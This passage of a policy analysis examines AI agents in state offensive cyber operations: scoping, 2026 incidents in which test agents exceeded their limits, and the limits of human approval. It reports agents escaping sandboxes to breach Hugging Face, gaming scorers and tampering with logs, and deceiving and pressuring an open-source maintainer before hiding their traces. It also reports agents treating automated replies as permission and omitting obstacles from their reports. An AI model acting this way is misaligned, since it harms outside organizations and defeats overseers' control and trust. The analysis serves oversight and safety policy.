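A written scope works without the target's consent. An intelligence service can list networks, forbidden actions and an expiry date as precisely as the shipbuilder did, and it can name the officer responsible for the agent. It can also hold risky commands until that officer approves or rejects them, and keep a log that the agent can't change. Commercial testers accept such limits and still find weaknesses that clients pay to know about, which is evidence against the claim that a tightly limited agent is useless. But a client wants its testers to be careful and can give them a password or a hint if the limits leave them stuck, whereas a foreign target won't help.

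The service has a harder time enforcing the scope because it can't install a firewall between two of the shipbuilder's machines. Its limits on the agent are weakest inside the shipbuilder's network, where most of the table's controls would be.

Stop conditions transfer only in part for a similar reason. In a commercial test, the shipbuilder notices that a server has failed and phones the testers. In an offensive operation, the service has no contact at the shipbuilder, and nobody there knows whom to call. The service has to watch for harm itself, using an agent that may not recognize harm, so it should stop on weaker signs of trouble than a commercial tester would.

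Nothing can replace the owner's consent. It gives the testers a known owner who can tell them what each server does and who has accepted some risk in exchange for better security. The contract and the insurance determine who pays if something breaks. The US program that lets private companies attack criminal groups has contracts and may require a bond, but those arrangements are between the company and the government, and a school whose email shares a server with the criminals has not agreed to them.

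A service could fill a small part of this gap by giving the control team's role to someone outside the operation, who would see the scope and the live log, ask who else uses a server, and have the power to stop the agent. She would know less about the network than the shipbuilder's own staff, and she would work for the state that is attacking it. Happe and colleagues treat human approval as a safety measure against accidents by well-meaning operators, which can't stop people who intend harm. Her role would have the same limit, so she could protect a bystander from the agent's mistakes but not from a government that has decided to accept the damage.

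## Do agents stay within the limits they are given?

Agents usually stay within their limits, but not reliably enough for an official to sign an authorization that assumes they will. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real organizations that their testers had not intended as targets. In a later simulation, one of the newest models completed an attack on an outside target in almost three in ten runs. It still did so occasionally after the testers specified what was in scope.

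Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests of how well a model can hack. These tests differ from a state operation in many ways, but in both, someone tells the agent to break into one system and expects it to leave everything else alone.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access, and could fetch software packages only through an internal service. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, so the agents were limited mainly by this technical barrier. Most of what is known about how the barrier failed comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

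On July 8, agents got through the internal service to the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold material about their tasks. They found login credentials that some of its users had left exposed, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into the company's live systems. They ran code on 41 of its machines, downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to internal credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They also used an account and an application that belonged to customers of two other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

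OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they left each other messages in the shared service. About 1,200 agents used this message board between July 7 and 13, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt's (2026) summary of an outside review by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research. The full report found that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). At least one agent considered another's uploads malicious and refused to take part, according to an excerpt quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

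Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network started a separate investigation. Drawing on OpenAI's conference talk, the programmer Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that the company had already revoked them because of the attack. By then it was July 20, twelve days after the agents had reached the internet and a week after the breach had ended.

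OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice:

- By May 26, agents in training runs had reached the internet through the same internal service. At around that time an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, monitoring software raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run didn't have to stop.
- On July 5, after the internal service had crashed, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They closed the weaknesses they knew about, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, a day before agents found another way out.

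OpenAI missed and failed to act on several of these signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response, and says the leaders in charge of incident response didn't grasp the significance of the message board in early July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside reviewers to examine only July 7 to 13, so their review can't settle how serious those misses were. The three reviewers spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises.

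### Why OpenAI's agents went that far

OpenAI blames an unusual combination of hard tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The set of 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to end up on the board.

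Training had made the problem worse by sometimes rewarding the research model behind most of the breach for probing its surroundings and getting answers in ways its trainers hadn't intended. The model did this more often as training went on. An agent that learns to look for a way around every obstacle will sometimes try to get around security barriers too.

Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for the solutions to their tasks. Greenblatt reports that within four hours they had a cheat that worked across ExploitGym, and that they then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept it, including by trying to tamper with logs. For this reason, Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

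Whether an agent is trying to find an answer or to satisfy a scorer matters to anyone who relies on its report, because an agent trying to satisfy a scorer also has a reason to hide how it got the answer. OpenAI found attempts to erase or alter records, but none of those it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. It found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers.

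### Test environments left open

In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during its own cyber evaluations. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a configuration error had left a test environment run by another company connected to the open internet, so the agents didn't have to defeat a barrier to reach those systems.

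The security firm Irregular mistakenly gave OpenAI models internet access during a test against a fictional company, and the models broke into a real website with the same name, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

In August, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that a model at Meta had hacked another company during testing. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists the case among comparable incidents. In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and accessed both public and non-public files.

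### The institute's 122 runs

AISI's own case is the most useful one for estimating how often agents exceed their limits, because AISI published both the incidents and the total number of runs. In late July 2026, it was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The agents were supposed to attack only the simulated networks.

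In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent also acted against real people or organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used false identities it had created to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

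The activity began on July 25, but AISI's security staff did not notice it until the morning of July 28, when general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. They then stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no real-world harm, but admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was alert.

Agents went out of bounds in 8 percent of the runs, but the rate varied widely between models. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 percent), while the other five models stayed within bounds in all 44 of their combined runs. These rates can't be treated as simple probabilities because the runs weren't independent. One Mythos 5 agent left public messages, accounts and files that later agents found and used, and this misconduct made theirs more likely.

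AISI attributes this behavior partly to the difficulty of the task and, in some runs, to an error in the instructions that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without leaving the intended scope. It also says that nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders or not to deceive people, because that hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so better instructions would probably not have prevented every case.

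### A simulation with a clearer scope

AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, this time with other language models simulating the entire outside world, including websites and people, so that no real harm was possible. AISI asked GPT-6 Astra to complete a cyber evaluation, again with its cyber filters switched off, and checked whether it would attack software outside the test. It completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others use, in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

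AISI also tried stricter instructions that limited the test to a list of local systems. GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed an attack on a target elsewhere on the simulated internet, according to Help Net Security. This is the best evidence so far that a clear written limit may not be enough, because the agent is unlikely to have misread it.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, while the two older models never asked. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission protects outsiders only if the agent has to wait for a clear answer from someone authorized to give it.

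AISI considers the model's awareness of the simulation to be the test's main weakness. A model that notices signs of a simulation may attack more freely because nobody can get hurt, or behave better because it suspects somebody is watching. AISI concludes only that it is "possible" the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

In one of OpenAI's own tests, however, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI also maintains in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security restrictions.

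Both sets of results can be right, since the scenarios differed and a model may learn to avoid one kind of violation while becoming more inclined to another. An official who had seen only one of the two tests would have picked the model that did worse on the other. A few days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

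### Four reasons why agents leave their scope

**The boundary has a gap.** Engineers left gaps by mistake in Anthropic's evaluations and in Irregular's test. They can look for such gaps before they start an agent, but they keep making these mistakes. AISI also made a configuration error in the Zero Energy test, though it put no outsider at risk because the agents had no internet connection. OpenAI's barrier failed because the agents found weaknesses that nobody knew about, which checking the settings would not have revealed.

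Some instructions are ambiguous. AISI normally gives its cyber tasks a defined scope and rules, but in July its instructions didn't mention deceiving strangers. "Use your best judgement" is just as open to interpretation. Clearer wording helps in these cases and takes almost no effort.

**The agent misjudges where it is.** The models that broke into the real website in Irregular's test may have believed it was part of the exercise. AISI can't say when its agents knew they were dealing with real people, and describes the evidence as mixed. In a state operation, an agent that mistook a hospital's server for part of an exercise would have no reason to spare it. Telling the agent that everything it can reach is real might help, but one that has seen many realistic tests might not believe it.

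**The agent disregards a clear limit.** GPT-6 Astra did this under AISI's rewritten scope. OpenAI's agents arguably did too, since one of them ran into a network block and got around it. They may have seen the block as part of the task, which was to break through barriers, but that explanation is less plausible for the agents that tried to hide what they had done. More careful wording does little to prevent this. The limit needs a barrier that works whatever the agent decides, as the rules for penetration testing already recommend.

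The causes often combine. In AISI's July case, open internet access, an incomplete instruction and perhaps a mistaken belief about what was real all contributed to the same attack. The causes also look alike to outsiders. If the shipbuilder's maintenance contractor finds an agent in its network, the contractor can't tell whether a filter failed, an officer gave a careless instruction or the agent ignored her order.

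### What the rates do not show

These figures don't estimate how often an agent run by a military or intelligence service would exceed its orders. The tests had no rules of engagement, no list of protected sites such as hospitals, and no commander the agent had to consult. An armed force's agent might exceed its orders less often if it were given careful instructions, or more often because real networks have many more connections to outsiders than a test range does.

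Developers emphasize that, for the tests, they had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have. That is reassuring for ordinary users, but less so for a state running an offensive operation, which would have to remove or loosen any filter that blocks hacking. In that respect, the test conditions are closer to state use than the public product is.

A state could keep other safeguards. After the breach, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by more than 99 percent when the model ran in OpenAI's commercial programming tool, with standing instructions that encourage it to stay within bounds. OpenAI also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. These are good results, but they come from the developer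 and concern a kind of failure it already knew about. A model might also recognize the test and behave better than it would in real use.

The Hugging Face figures are even harder to turn into a rate. Roughly 58 percent of the agents on the message board joined the attack, but that count excludes agents that never found the board. Agents on the board could also read one another's suggestions and use stolen credentials that others had posted, so the figure shows how readily the behavior spread in a group but little about what a single agent would have done alone.

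The tests also don't show whether agents are worse than people at staying within limits, because nobody gave the same tasks to a comparable group of human operators. People also misread orders, enter the wrong machine and cut corners. But a human hacker would probably be less likely to attack strangers to pass an exam, if only because they could go to prison. A person also works on only a few targets at a time, whereas OpenAI had hundreds of agents in the same attack.

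### Changes since the summer

OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the breach and stopped training it on July 25. The company is adding a second, independent layer of network isolation, more monitoring, and tools for halting an evaluation quickly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* commits the company to guarding against unauthorized actions by the model as well as against malicious users. AISI is adding precise network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It will also check that each task can be solved within the rules.

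Most of these measures contain the agent rather than rely on its good behavior, which is sensible because the newest results give little sign that the behavior is improving. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developer intends. It also reports that the new model showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested and was more likely to omit known obstacles when describing its work. The blogger thezvi, who quotes these passages in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

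### Reading an authorization with this in mind

An authorization sets out what an agent may do, but the evidence from 2026 gives the official who signs it no good reason to assume the agent will comply. Her state will generally be responsible if the agent exceeds its limits, so she needs to know what it could reach if it ignored all of them. If it could reach the maintenance contractor's network, she should either have someone close that route or judge the operation as one that may affect the contractor.

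She should also ask what happens if the task turns out to be impossible. In the shipbuilder example, the agent was told to copy the design files for one engine, but the files weren't there. OpenAI's and AISI's agents were in much the same position when they started looking elsewhere. An order that ends with "if the files are not on this network, report that and stop" gives the agent a permitted way to fail. She shouldn't rely on that sentence alone, but leaving it out makes a violation more likely.

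Test results are worth requesting if they come from the same model, with the same tools, instructions and safeguards that the operation will use. Even if agents rarely leave their scope in those tests, a violation can be likely when many run at once. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving its scope, the chance that at least one did would be 70 percent. The agents in the Hugging Face breach were not independent, and one that found a way out could share it with the others. Separating agents so that they can't exchange messages or reuse each other's accounts therefore matters as much as making each one more likely to stay within its limits.

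The official can't count on hearing about a violation from the people it affects, either. Hugging Face helped OpenAI identify its own agents by publishing what had happened and cooperating with the company. But a foreign contractor that discovers a state's agent has no reason to call the official, and may not know that she exists.

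## Can people supervise agents that act faster than they can read?

In a hypothetical cyber command, 200 agents each request approval six times an hour, and a reviewer needs three minutes per request. Each hour's 1,200 requests take 60 hours to review, so 60 people have to be on duty at all times. With 40-hour weeks and no holidays, the command would need 252 reviewers.

If software approves the routine requests and passes on only 1 percent of the 1,200 made each hour, 12 reach a person, who can review them in 36 minutes. But suppose 12 of the 1,200 are serious, for example because they would take an agent into an outsider's network. If the filter flags 90 percent of these, an average of 1.2 an hour, or about 29 a day, still go ahead without anyone seeing them.

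People can therefore supervise fast agents only if something else selects what the supervisors see. Supervision also depends on how carefully they check what reaches them, which researchers have studied in several settings but rarely in offensive operations.

### Programmers who approve almost everything

Programmers already get many permission requests from AI agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. But 62 percent of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

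Anthropic also commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands during a coding session. Partway through, the test replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. Testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic filter blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

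Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with its filter. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. An officer who answers for an operation has more reason to check, but her task is harder. The testers saw an obviously dangerous command, while a request to enter the maintenance contractor's network might look like any other login.

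Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the filter missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. At those rates, the hypothetical command's filter would each hour send a reviewer about 15 requests, 5 of them harmless, and miss 2 serious ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A vague order from an officer could cause the same error.

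Experienced users seem to move from approving each step to watching the agent work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users. This can work well for programming because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of the code, but an officer who interrupts an agent after it has entered the contractor's network can't undo the entry.

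### Security analysts and false reassurance

Security analysts check less carefully when an AI tells them something is safe. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a trial at Microsoft in which 167 analysts sorted emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the verdicts of Microsoft's AI agent, some of which Bono had deliberately made wrong. When the agent cleared a malicious email, 46 percent of these analysts missed it, compared with 17 percent of those without the agent.

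When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, 54 percent of the analysts who saw its verdict agreed. Among those who hadn't seen the verdict, 48 percent also judged the email malicious, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Of these experiments, this one tested the people most like those who run cyber operations, although they were defending a network and spent under a minute on each email. Each analyst also saw only one email that the agent had wrongly cleared, and Microsoft sells the agent. The result about reassurance is worrying for offensive operations because an officer may be least inclined to check reports such as "no one else uses this server", even though they are the kind that most need checking.

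Reviewing everything the filter clears would take another 59 reviewers in the hypothetical command, and it wouldn't solve the problem. If they missed 46 percent of the serious requests, as Bono's analysts did, about one serious request would still get through every two hours.

Too many warnings can also make people inattentive. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) reports that intrusion alarms often have false alarm rates above 95 percent. In its experiment, 51 people each judged 50 login alerts, with a false alarm rate of either 50 or 86 percent. Both groups judged about three quarters of the alerts correctly on average. Participants could still have missed many attacks, because someone in the second group who dismissed every alert would have been right 86 percent of the time. Participants also had no time limit and typically finished in about 16 minutes, so the experiment was very different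 from a night shift.

### Cadets who identified aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the best evidence from a military population. In the study, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly. They then received sometimes incorrect advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

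In the easier rounds with AI advice, the advice led the cadets to switch to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for young, university-educated members of the public. These percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

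Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better judgment, but they can't prove it. The public sample came from an earlier experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), and the cadets answered three years later. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

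Both groups apparently also rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust, because a rejection meant that someone kept their first answer. Judging by the number of trials, the count seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI.

An officer deciding about the contractor's network may have little to check the agent's report against, whereas the cadets could check the shape of a wing against a guide. The experiment also couldn't test whether people overlook a problem when the AI gives no warning. A filter's mistakes reach the outside world this way, when it misses a problem and people overlook it too.

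Air defense crews have made both kinds of error. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), whose case studies include Army and Navy air defense incidents, reports that the crew had rejected their combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. In 2003, US Patriot units, which relied heavily on automation, shot down a British and an American aircraft.

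Experience and a stake in the outcome probably help. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine of the studies it reviewed and none in four others. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did the kind of task they do at work. The result from Anthropic's paid testers may therefore understate how well trained officers would do. But Bono's analysts were professionals doing a familiar task, and they still missed nearly half of the emails the agent had wrongly cleared.

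### When the agent can't ask

An agent hidden in a hostile network may be unable to ask for approval without risking detection. Every message to its operator creates traffic that defenders might notice, especially if the messages follow a regular pattern. While the agent waits for an answer, it stays on a machine where somebody may find it. If the network has no internet connection, the agent may have no way to ask.

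An officer can prepare for this in several ways:

| Arrangement | When it works well | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Advance limits: the agent may take listed actions on listed systems without asking | The officer could assess those systems beforehand | The agent meets a situation nobody foresaw, or the approval is out of date |
| Scheduled check-ins: the agent reports and collects decisions at set times | Questions can wait for hours | A check-in exposes the agent, or harm happens between two of them |
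| Stopping when contact is lost | Doing nothing is safe | A bad connection ends a sound operation, or the agent stops halfway through a change |

Regular check-ins and expiring permissions work better together. Suppose an agent checks in every six hours for 30 days, and one check-in in ten fails by chance. If it has to stop after a single failure, it will last about two and a half days on average. If each successful check-in renews its permission for 24 hours, only four failures in a row will stop it, and the chance of that during the month is about 1 percent. The disadvantage is that the agent can keep working for up to 24 hours after the officer loses contact with it.

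The order also has to define "stop", because an agent that freezes after moving half a database could do more harm than one that finishes the move or reverses it. The agent should begin nothing new and have instructions for handling any change already in progress.

Claude Code has a comparable default. According to Anthropic, the agent must turn to a person after the filter blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and the program ends if it is running where it can't ask anyone. Abandoning an intrusion has much more serious consequences than ending a programming job, so the comparison shows only that such a default is practical to build.

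Answers also need protection, because a defender who discovers the connection could send a false approval. Separate software should check each answer's digital signature before letting the agent proceed. The software should also treat silence or a vague reply as a refusal, so that the agent can't take an automated reply as permission, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did.

Limits set in advance are reasonable for reading and copying files inside an approved network. Entering another organization's network can usually wait for a check-in. If an agent can't contact the officer, it shouldn't disrupt anything the officer hasn't already assessed. This rule would prevent some operations, but a lack of contact is a poor reason to give an agent more authority. No published test appears to compare these arrangements for an offensive agent.

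### Does human review help a faster opponent?

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that although AI can collect and sort information almost instantly, the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. It also argues that an opponent who takes people out of the decision can act many times faster.

The article cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software weakness and the first observed attack that uses it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. Some attackers now start stealing data within minutes of getting into a network.

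Rules may also slow one side more than the other. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute warn that organizations without suitable rules must choose between using agents they can't properly oversee and accepting a delay that adversaries don't face. Shahriar and colleagues found that offensive agents in the research literature are more autonomous than defensive ones, which often have to wait for human approval.

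The Cipher Brief also argues that if reviewers repeat the agent's work, the agent saves little time, and if they don't, their approval may mean nothing. An officer who approves an action without understanding it slows the operation down without making it safer.

Most of this is a good argument for automating defense, where a person who takes an hour to approve a software repair may be too late. But an intelligence service that breaks into the shipbuilder's network can usually choose when to act, and many such operations take weeks to plan. Five approvals of 20 minutes each would have added only about 11 percent to GPT-6.2 Astra's median time of 15.4 hours on the Zero Energy range. GTG-1002's human operators made a similar number of decisions themselves in each intrusion.

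Pausing to check can even help the operation. Dotterrer and colleagues point out that an attacker often gets only one chance at a stage, because a failed attempt alerts the defenders. Spending a few minutes on checks is better than losing access that took weeks to gain.

The dilemma is also less severe than it looks, because an officer can supervise the agent without repeating its work. She can check what the agent has no information about, such as whether prosecutors are watching the same server or whether her government would accept the risk of discovery.

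Some delays do mean missing the chance to carry out an operation. If the target will repair a weakness within a day, waiting overnight for an answer uses up a third of the time available. In wartime, a system may matter for only an hour. Such cases need the duty officer or the narrow advance permission already suggested for urgent disruptions. The competitive argument is a persuasive reason not to require human approval for every password an agent tries, but a weak reason not to require it for the few steps that affect outsiders. The article itself recommends different rules for reversible and irreversible actions.

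### What makes a review more than a formality

Asking people for fewer decisions is the best-supported approach. In Bono's study, analysts could find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute with the agent's help. About 83 percent of that gain came from removing emails the agent classified as harmless, and 17 percent came from its verdicts and explanations. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people made less effort when the AI seemed confident. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the uncertain ones to people.

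That policy needs to change for intrusions, because an agent can be confident and wrong about who owns a server. Requests to disrupt a system or enter a new organization should go to a person no matter how confident the agent is.

It may also help if agents ask people to approve larger steps. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous, but the higher rate suggests that they read the plans. An officer would probably learn more from one plan for entering the contractor's network than from 40 separate commands.

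The evidence has to be easy to check, and tests of this give mixed results. Explanations helped the analysts in Bono's study work faster, but the agent also gave plausible explanations for its false verdicts. Anthropic's filter sees the user's instructions and the agent's commands but not the agent's arguments for them, so those arguments can't lead it to a bad decision. The filter did worse when Anthropic added the agent's messages and tool results. Although this result comes from a filter, an officer could also look at the proposed command before reading the agent's case for it.

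An AI can also collect the evidence and leave the conclusion to a person. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an assistant in a security operations center that gathered information from several systems and drafted reports, while analysts made the final decision. Experienced analysts had access to it for four months, but because they chose whether to use it, it is hard to tell from the trial whether it improved their decisions. For *Policy and Technical Recommendations for Integrating Autonomy into Military Offensive Cyberspace Operations* (2025), Wettstein built separate screens for controlling a simulated cyber agent with a human in, on or out of the loop. He argues that such interfaces are the main technical means of oversight, but his are a proof of concept.

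*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested the effect of time pressure in medicine, where pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI support. In 38 of them, about 7 percent, the experts abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. Refusing a request should therefore take no more clicks than approving it.

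Long shifts are another risk. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5 percent of dangerous commands after they had reviewed 50 requests. At 12 requests an hour, an officer would pass 50 in a little over four hours. The testers' requests probably came much faster, so an officer might tire later, but a service could change reviewers before they reach 50 requests and measure whether that helps.

None of these experiments properly tested the power to refuse, because participants faced little or no penalty for saying no. An officer who refuses may waste weeks of her colleagues' work and have to explain herself to a commander who wanted the operation. She also needs to know enough about the operation to object. The Cipher Brief describes a Microsoft program in which Americans entered changes to government cloud systems on behalf of engineers in China. These "digital escorts" often didn't understand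 the changes, so their authority to stop one was of little use. A service could protect its reviewers by letting unanswered requests lapse and by having someone outside the operation assess the reviewers' work.

Keeping records of refusals is also an untested idea, and the numbers would be hard to interpret. A reviewer who approves all 1,000 requests may be careless, or the agents may have asked only for reasonable things. A service can find out by planting requests that clearly exceed the scope but do nothing if approved, as Anthropic's study did. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way with false images of weapons. If a reviewer stops only 3 of 20 planted requests, her other approvals are weak evidence that those requests were reasonable.
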